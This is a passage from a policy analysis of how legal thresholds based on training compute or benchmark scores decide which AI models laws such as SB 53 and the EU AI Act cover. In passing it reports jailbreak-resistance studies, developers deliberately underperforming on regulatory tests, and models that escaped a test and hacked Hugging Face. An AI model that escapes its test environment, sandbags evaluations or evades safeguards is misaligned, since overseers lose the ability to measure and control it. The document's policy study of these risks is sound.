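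At least one company's safety policy treats such models separately. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company tests models trained on DNA, protein and chemical data for their ability to simulate biological interactions and help design harmful substances. It tests language models differently, including with questions about weapons development and supervised experiments that measure how much they help people in a laboratory. No cutoff on a general index could replace this division, because a cutoff low enough to include Rowan would also cover thousands of harmless models.

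### From dangerous abilities to harm

A model that knows how to do something dangerous may refuse to help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models for hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent misuse and the severity of what they produced when they complied. It found only weak to moderate correlations between the three, from 0.33 to 0.56.

Refusal rates can also be misleading. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 language models and found almost no overall relationship between how often a model refused and how often it produced hazardous biological output. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests hardly ever produced any. Among the other 27, models that refused more often produced more hazardous output, apparently because they were also better at biology. The refusal rate was therefore a useful sign only when it was very high. Biological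 skill predicted hazardous output well, but part of that link may come from the method, because a model must produce valid output before it can produce hazardous output.

A model may also do harm that no user asked for. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored how inclined models were to behave dangerously in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), and compared the results with LMArena ratings. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was about 0.10, so the rating was almost useless for predicting conduct. LMArena ratings reflect what voters like as well as what models can do, so this comparison tests general capability less directly than one with the ECI would.

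Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The correlation between capability and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, depending on the type of attack. More capable models also told users what they wanted to hear more often. The models dated from 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since, but the results still show that greater capability does not automatically make a model behave better.

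Access can outweigh all of this. For example, a very capable model might be available only to vetted companies, where one employee wants to misuse it. If that employee has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 50% chance of carrying out an attack, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05. A much weaker model might have no working safeguards and be available for anyone to download. If 500 people try to misuse it and each has a 2% chance of success, the expected number is 10, which is 200 times as high. The stronger model would then be the greater danger only if one attack with it did more than 200 times as much damage as one with the weaker model.

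Although the numbers are invented, a situation like this has occurred. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to participants in its software security programme, while the start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. A cyber score would correctly have put Mythos Preview far ahead, but it would not have shown who could use the model.

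In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly read the EU's AI Act as making high capability necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, so a leading model with near-perfect safeguards might not qualify. They also think the Act is wrong to require high capability. For example, image generators well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fake pictures of real people on a large scale. The EU's Digital Services Act instead places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use.

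Hacker and colleagues still accept that lawmakers may have practical reasons to use a benchmark score, a compute figure or company size to limit who has to comply. A threshold can spare small companies and direct officials to the most likely sources of trouble. But they object to the suggestion that models below the threshold cannot pose systemic risk.

### An index built from risk tests

If general tests are too far removed from danger, one alternative is to build a composite index from tests of risky behaviour. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents one such index, the Systemic Risk Index. It uses the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.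 The index draws 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, and its first edition covers 18 models. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

Each model first answers the items in their original wording, but these answers do not count because the model may have memorised them. The model then answers four altered versions of each item, for example with different wording or a more casual tone. Finally, another AI model turns the item into a realistic work scenario with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to complete the task. Fixed rules grade the answers where possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna independently grade the rest using each benchmark's criteria.

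Visitors to the website can choose between an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item. Gemma 4 31B and the much older Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. Across the 18 models, worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than averages. Some of that drop would occur by chance, because the lowest of several noisy results is nearly always below their average. The worst-case score is still useful because someone planning an attack can rephrase a request until a version works.

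The index can also take capability into account. If s is a model's safety score and c is its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then

combined score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where the visitor sets the weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose a strong model called Maple behaves well and a weak one called Hazel behaves badly.

| | Safety (s) | Capability (c) | Combined, w = 0 | Combined, w = 0.5 |
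|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 85 | 53 | 85 | 63 |
| Hazel | 60 | 20 | 60 | 69 |

Maple looks safer than Hazel when capability has no weight in the score, but the order reverses at a capability weight of about 0.4, so Hazel looks safer when capability and behaviour count equally. At a weight of 1, behaviour has no effect and the least capable model gets the best score. No experiment can establish the right weight, but readers can at least see on the website which one was chosen.

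The formula also treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of how much damage a model could do, which is the problem that risk tests were supposed to solve. The index has no test of hazardous biology and no dedicated test of hacking. Rebasing the index would also change the combined measure. When GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 between versions of the index, a model like Maple with the same scores would have fallen from 63 to about 60 on the combined measure without behaving any differently.

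The AI graders seem reasonably reliable. Their agreement with human raters was 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.82 between the two humans. But the comparison used fewer than 100 answers, including only five about loss of control. It also pooled all the models, so it can't rule out that the graders favour models from their own families. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the graders, took most of the top places.

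Rewriting may also have changed what some items tested. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation items, and half for those with only the wording or tone changed. A low manipulation score may therefore reflect changed questions. If safety tests with the same label often give conflicting results, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest, a category's score also depends heavily on which tests the researchers included.

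Emmerson and colleagues present the index as a summary of evidence and warn that it does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. Readers may miss this warning. Of the 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### How a cutoff misclassifies models

Even if general capability tracked danger perfectly, a score would sometimes put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, because every score contains some error. Epoch's table from around the end of 2025 gives each model's ECI an interval that allows for noise in the test results. If a law at that time had set its threshold at 152, a model whose interval included 152 could have been put on the wrong side.

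| Model | ECI | Interval | Classification at 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | Covered, but not securely |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 | Covered, but not securely |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 | Not covered, but not securely |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6 to 150.0 | Securely not covered |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.5 to 152.5 | Not covered, but not securely |

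A classification is secure here if the score's whole interval lies on one side of the line. Grok 4's classification is secure, but Gemini 3 Pro's is not, even though it has the highest score in the table. GPT-5.2's unrounded score is 152.03, so the law would cover it by only 0.03 points. If these are 90% intervals with roughly bell-shaped errors, there is about a 9% chance that Gemini 3 Pro's true score is below the line, and the chance for GPT-5.2 is close to 50%. None of the models Epoch listed was securely above 152.

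A false positive is a model that the law covers unnecessarily. Its developer pays for audits and reports, customers may have to wait for the product, and officials spend time on it that they could have spent on a more dangerous model. A false negative is a dangerous model that the law does not cover. It may reach the public without the tests or safeguards that would have prevented serious harm, and nobody can recall it once the developer has released it for download.

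Lawmakers can weigh these costs against each other. Let p be the probability that a model belongs above the line, M the cost of missing such a model and N the cost of regulating one needlessly. Covering the model is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

If failing to regulate a model that belongs above the line is 19 times as bad as regulating one needlessly, the law should cover any model with more than a 5% chance of belonging above the line. With a 90% interval, this means covering every model whose interval extends past 152. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the law should cover only models that are more likely than not to belong above the line.

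The cautious rule would cover Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 scores two points higher than Qwen3-Max but would not be covered, because its interval is much narrower. This looks unfair, but it gives Qwen3-Max's developer a reason to submit more test results, which would probably narrow the interval. The opposite rule, covering only models whose whole interval is above the line, would cover no models in this example and would reward developers for publishing as little as possible.

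A simpler safety margin would treat scores near the threshold as undecided. A rule might automatically cover models above 155, exempt those below 149, and require a second test for those in between. On Epoch's figures, seven models would have needed the second test, and none would have been covered automatically.

Another general exam would help show whether a model's true score is above 152, but not whether the model is dangerous. A test of hacking or biological skill would measure the danger more directly. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and that 16 of the dangerous models and 20 of the harmless ones score above 152. A test of dangerous skills then correctly classifies 15 of those 16 dangerous models and 18 of those 20 harmless ones.

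| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| General score alone | 4 | 20 |
| General score, then specific test | 5 | 2 |
| Lower line for the general score, then specific test | 2 | 4 |

Adding the second test removes most of the needless regulation, but it misses the four dangerous models that never reached it and wrongly clears one more. The last row assumes that a lower line on the general score sends 19 dangerous and 40 harmless models to the second test, which correctly identifies 18 of the dangerous models and 36 of the harmless ones. This approach misses fewer dangerous models and regulates fewer harmless ones than the general score alone, but testers have to examine 59 models instead of 36.

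Rowan would still not be covered, because it has no general score to compare with even the lower threshold. To cover such models, a law needs a separate criterion, such as a biology test for any model trained mainly on DNA or protein data.

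## What current laws use to decide which models are covered

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, included the kind of separate criterion needed to cover a model like Rowan. Its reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own frontier AI laws, but not the 10^23 one. These laws also cover only models designed for general use, so Rowan would be exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

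The states' definitions use the number of training operations and company revenue. The EU's AI Act bases its definition on capability, so a test score could in principle decide whether a model is covered, but the Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. Neither the states' definitions nor the Act names a leaderboard, composite index or individual benchmark.

| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties | Start |
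|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | All providers of such models | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 |

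### The EU's capability test

Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, puts a model in the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

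Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities count as high-impact if they equal or surpass those already seen in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and the Act leaves open how many models count as the most advanced and how close a score must be to match them. Suppose the five leading models score 160, 158, 157, 155 and 154 on some index, and a new model scores 155. It matches the fourth model but is five points behind the first. Even if everyone accepted the index, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the new model qualifies.

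The compute figure usually makes this argument unnecessary. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. *Legal Considerations* points out that a model trained with less can still qualify on its capabilities. The state laws have no capability-based alternative. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify in the EU but falls outside all three state definitions.

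A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

Benchmark results are an obvious form of evidence for such an argument, and they become more useful to providers every year because the standard is relative. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 is still above the threshold in 2026, but its provider could now point to dozens of stronger models. A low score helps the provider here and is easy to produce, so the Commission would need to know how the tests were run before relying on them.

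When the Commission decides for itself whether to designate a model, it has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Besides the ones already mentioned, they include:

- the amount of training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the types of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access.

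The benchmark criterion covers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The annex sets no weights for the criteria and no minimum score, so the Commission could designate a model with middling scores and a huge number of users, or one with very high scores and few users.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it writes itself and which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. A named benchmark or index could therefore enter EU law without a new statute, and expert studies for the EU have proposed how to do this.

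### The 10^26 cutoff in three states

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total.

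A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, according to the National Law Review. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical". New York's law begins to apply on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits of large developers.

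Compute and revenue determine which developers are covered, and capability is considered only after that. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds it uses to recognise capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

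The company chooses those thresholds and the tests behind them, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. So if a company wrote "a score of 70% on this hacking test requires stronger security" into its framework, that score could have legal consequences, but only if the company had exceeded the compute cutoff.

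Other lawmakers have proposed thresholds based on spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. Accountants routinely check figures like these, but spending is an even rougher guide to capability than compute, since prices fall and some companies waste more than others.

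### Who can change the definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 was broader and more flexible. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, through regulation, which developers the law covers.

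California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The definitions change only if the legislature then passes an amendment. The vetoed SB 1047 would instead have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027.

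The Illinois text is similar to SB 53 but sets a slower schedule. Starting in 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report every year and include any changes to the law that it recommends.

Technical progress keeps making any numerical threshold outdated, so an EU-style power to amend it works better than a fixed number. But the states' approach of writing the definition into statute has an advantage too. *Legal Considerations* notes that a statutory definition is harder to challenge in court than one written by an agency, and a company facing expensive duties has good reason to sue.

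### Why lawmakers chose compute

The review clause in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria support using compute to decide which models are covered, although the clause doesn't mention compute.

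Compute does well on the first two. For a standard language model, the number of operations in pretraining is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that are active at each step, and the tokens make up its training data. A developer that plans to train 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens can work out on paper that it will use about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It would know that it was above the EU's line and below California's before it had rented a single chip.

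Lawmakers also had a scientific reason to expect models trained with more compute to be more capable. In 2020, researchers including Jared Kaplan found that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, a pattern known as a scaling law. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%. For years, models with lower loss were also clearly better at most tasks.

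Compute is also harder to fake than a capability score, because a developer that uses less of it will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. This is a real advantage, but it depends heavily on the methods staying the same.

### What a compute cutoff misses

The scaling laws describe how models improve with more compute when training methods stay fixed, but developers keep improving those methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much compute each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. The estimate is an average with a lot of uncertainty, and it applies more to matching existing models than to surpassing them. Even if the true rate were only threefold, after two years a model could fall well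 below the cutoff and still match the capability that originally took 10^26 operations, because it would need only about a ninth of the compute.

How a compute cutoff should change over time depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the cutoff has to fall as methods improve, and it will eventually cover models that hobbyists can train. If they want to cover only the current leaders, the cutoff should follow the leaders' compute, which may rise or fall. The state laws do not clearly choose between these aims. They define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, but the term "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models.

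The same ambiguity affects forecasts that the cutoff will soon cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these would be far behind the 2030 frontier, but most would probably still be more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they wrote the law. It is therefore hard to call their inclusion a mistake on safety grounds.

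A more specific gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a large model, has it produce answers or reasoning, and trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model gets much of the benefit of the larger one's training with a fraction of the operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. California's definition, which New York's now matches, has no such clause. The EU's Act partly addresses the problem in a recital, an explanatory passage, which counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. That would include the compute used to produce the large model's answers, but apparently not the compute used to train the large model.

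All three states and the EU count training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning is less of a loophole than critics sometimes suggest. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining, so a single cutoff on total operations can't account for large differences in capability between models with the same total.

Computation at the time of use does not count, so using extended thinking or running a hundred copies of a model as a team of agents does not change the model's legal status.

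### Why most new Claude models may fall outside SB 53

In the Anthropic disclosure that backslashN highlighted, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, which matters legally because SB 53 counts training after pretraining too. If Kaplan had meant pretraining alone, the models could still have exceeded the law's threshold.

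Anyone applying the definitions has to check each model and the company separately. A hypothetical developer with a model family called Willow shows how the counting works.

| Model | How it was made | Total operations | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Base | Pretraining with 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Willow 1 | Willow Base plus 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
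| Willow 1.1 | Willow 1 plus another 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Willow Code | Willow Base plus 2.5 × 10^25 of coding practice | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Willow Mini | A new model, trained with 2 × 10^25 on Willow 1.1's answers | 2 × 10^25 | Probably not |

Willow 1.1 exceeds the threshold because its total includes the computing used to train earlier versions. Willow Code does not, because it was built from the base model without the extra training of Willow 1 and 1.1. Willow Mini's status is less certain because a regulator might argue that the computing used to produce Willow 1.1's answers counts toward Mini's training, but even then Mini's total would probably stay well under 10^26.

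This developer becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training Willow 1.1, no matter how much it earns. At that point, revenue above $500 million makes it a large frontier developer. The other four models remain outside the definition of a frontier model.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. If Kaplan's figures follow the statute's way of counting, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" in California, even though some were at the frontier in the ordinary sense. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, one model above 10^26, released or not, because its revenue is far above the limit. The word "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded that threshold. If the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did so, as a commenter on backslashN's post guessed, SB 53 covers the Claude models that probably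 matter most and misses those just behind them, which would be tolerable for a law of this kind.

The Illinois law shows most clearly how much Anthropic would have to do for a model under the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53's structure.

| Duty in the Illinois text | Does it reach a model below 10^26 from a covered developer? |
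|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company must have one, but it applies to frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report before release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No; the text only encourages it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Only in part |

The last row follows from the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks from frontier models. An employee who warns of a grave danger from a model below the threshold is therefore not reporting a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The text would still protect the employee if they reasonably believed the company had broken the law, and other whistleblower laws might apply.

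Companies can do more than the law requires, and Anthropic publishes safety reports on models without first checking whether they exceed SB 53's compute threshold. The larger gap is that a company could match Anthropic's methods, keep every model at 9 × 10^25 operations, and have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue and however capable its models. Before Kaplan's disclosure, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could build a leading model with so little compute.

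The disclosure also exposed a weakness in the claim that outsiders can verify compute. The commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, which fits 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov's revised guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25. A statement by the company therefore led a well-informed observer to move his guess from above the legal threshold to below it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on them would have overestimated it too.

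### What California could change

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due less than a month after the disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will determine how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53's findings, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), already said that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

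Political pressure to tighten the law has also grown. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. If legislators adopted these, less would depend on the 10^26 threshold, but they would still have to decide how much testing a small developer's model needs.

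The simplest fix would be to lower the cutoff to the EU's 10^25. That would cover many of the missing models, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Legislators could instead extend the duties to every general-purpose model from a covered developer, perhaps above some low minimum. This would close the gap for Anthropic without any new measurement, but it wouldn't cover a company that never trains a model above the cutoff.

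To cover that company, a law needs a criterion other than training operations, such as spending or capability. A capability score would only partly meet the review clause's own standards. Developers cannot know it before training, and they would argue about which tests and settings to use. It may be easier to verify than compute, at least for released models, because any competent laboratory can pay for access to a Claude model and test it, while only Anthropic can count the operations that went into it.

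## Proposals to put a capability score into law

The most detailed plans for a legal capability score come from the EU, where the AI Act defines its strictest category by capability but gives no method for measuring capability. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on applying the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The studies are advisory and do not state the Commission's position.

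### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to decide which models match the most advanced ones. The regulator would first choose benchmarks that are widely used, general, public, cheap and not yet saturated. The paper suggests four: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). It also proposes using small subsets of two tests for agents, but leaves these out of its worked example.

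To combine the results, they used principal components analysis, which replaces several overlapping measurements with a few numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. If each model were a dot on a chart, with its MMLU-Pro score on one axis and its GPQA Diamond score on the other, the dots would form a long, thin cloud, because models that are good at one test tend to be good at the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its combined score. The same method works for four tests, with a cloud in four dimensions.

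The method first subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that tests with more variable scores don't dominate. For two positively correlated tests, the first component then captures (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, where r is their correlation. A single number therefore keeps 90% of the variation if r is 0.8, but only about half if r is close to zero.

Hobbhahn and colleagues applied this to 33 models. The first component, which they interpret as general capability, captured 69% of the variation, and the next two captured 18% and 6%. With test results written as numbers from 0 to 1, the formula is

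score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights differ mainly because the tests have different spreads. Once the method adjusts for this, each test contributes between 23% and 26%, so the result is close to a plain average. In this example, the choice of tests mattered more than the statistical method. The researchers recommend a simplified version, with weights that are equal or set by the regulator, if the authority wants something a wide audience can follow.

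The regulator would then pick a reference model and use its score as the legal threshold. The example uses GPT-4o.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81% | 72% | 73% | 95% | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
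| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the threshold. The researchers call their choice of GPT-4o as the reference model arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If they had used o1-preview, the closest model to o1 in their data, only two models would have reached the threshold. The choice of reference model is a policy decision, and it affects coverage far more than the weights do.

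### How well the example holds up

The researchers tested their ranking by adding random errors and by removing tests and models. With errors of typically 2.5 percentage points on every test, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.966 with the original, so only 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Removing any one test left the correlation above 0.91. The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

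That conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a law depends on how accurately it scores the models close to the threshold. Under the formula, independent errors of 2.5 points on each test typically shift a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o, so if the threshold were GPT-4o's score, Mistral Large would have roughly a one in three chance of being placed on the wrong side of it.

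The data also contain mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of room before answering. The researchers point this out and describe their work as a proof of concept. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a MATH score of 73%, slightly above o1-preview's. That is hardly credible, and may be because the researchers filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates. Under a real law, a failed test run like DeepSeek-R1's could exempt a very capable model.

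To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in steps. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with illustrative cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed would take the expensive agent tests. If failing either cutoff is enough for an exemption, these steps would have exempted 22 of the 33 models before the agent tests, including none of the nine at or above the threshold.

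None of this evidence shows that the score identifies dangerous models. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, benchmarks used to classify models as a systemic risk should strongly predict that risk as well as capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues checked only whether the ranking was stable, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for this classification.

### Saturated tests and six-monthly updates

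Hobbhahn and colleagues count a test as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. In May 2025, they thought HumanEval might already be saturated and MMLU-Pro soon would be. Their data showed that o3-mini had already reached 95% on the hardest MATH problems. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it considered the test saturated. Probably none of these four tests can now distinguish well between the leading models.

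A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90, so no future model can score higher. An old threshold such as GPT-4o's 0.99 would still work, because today's leading models score well above it. A threshold near the frontier would not work, because the best models would all score a little under 4.90, and luck or errors in the answer keys could decide which ones the law covered.

Principal components analysis does not solve this problem automatically. If the regulator's data still include weak, old models, a saturated test separates them from strong ones and so keeps its weight until somebody decides to remove the test.

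The researchers therefore recommend revising the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. New tests would put the scores on a different scale, but the regulator can run GPT-4o on them and use its new score as the threshold, so the law still means "at least as capable as GPT-4o". Models close to GPT-4o might still move from one side of the threshold to the other, and the regulator would need lasting access to a model that its developer may want to retire.

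Moving the threshold to a newer model is harder. The researchers would place it between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that does not. Somebody must therefore decide which existing models count as "most advanced" before using the score to classify new ones.

They also expect some developers to aim for low scores. Their proposal would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower results, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. The regulator would prescribe the prompts, settings and number of runs. If the regulator got a substantially better result than the developer with the same methods, the regulator's result would count.

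The phrase "the same methods" leaves a gap. A developer could give its model poor tools for the agent tests and report them honestly, and the low score might be accepted. The researchers acknowledge that deliberate underperformance is easier on these tests. They also want public questions so that companies can assess themselves. This makes leaks more likely, though they suggest that the authority could keep some hidden tests of its own.

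### Deciding what counts as general-purpose

The Act places lighter duties on general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk, so regulators also have to decide which models are general-purpose. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed testing four cognitive domains:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
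- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The researchers reject simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they disagree with the simplified version of Hobbhahn and colleagues' method. They recommend rating each question instead. A language model applies written rules to judge how much of each ability a question demands, and the researchers' preferred collection has more than 16,000 questions rated this way. A model's ability in a domain is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

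Suppose a question hides an easy sum in a very long document. A model that fails it may be good at arithmetic but bad at searching. The method excludes this question when measuring reasoning because the question depends more on searching.

This design handles saturation better because a regulator can add harder questions without changing the scale, as long as the ratings stay consistent. Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 task and one in 100,000 could solve a level 5 task. Finding even one person at level 5 could mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating the top of the scale from easier tasks. The human comparison would therefore be least certain for the strongest models.

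The regulator must then turn the four domain scores into a yes-or-no decision, which can depend on the kind of average it uses. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, and the harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of 1/score. Uneven scores pull both below the arithmetic mean, the harmonic mean further. For example, an invented model called Aspen scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and another called Linden scores 0.76 in every domain. Aspen ranks above Linden on the arithmetic mean (0.775 against 0.76) but below it on the geometric mean (0.73) and the harmonic mean (0.69), because all three of Linden's means are 0.76.

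| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Domains at 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
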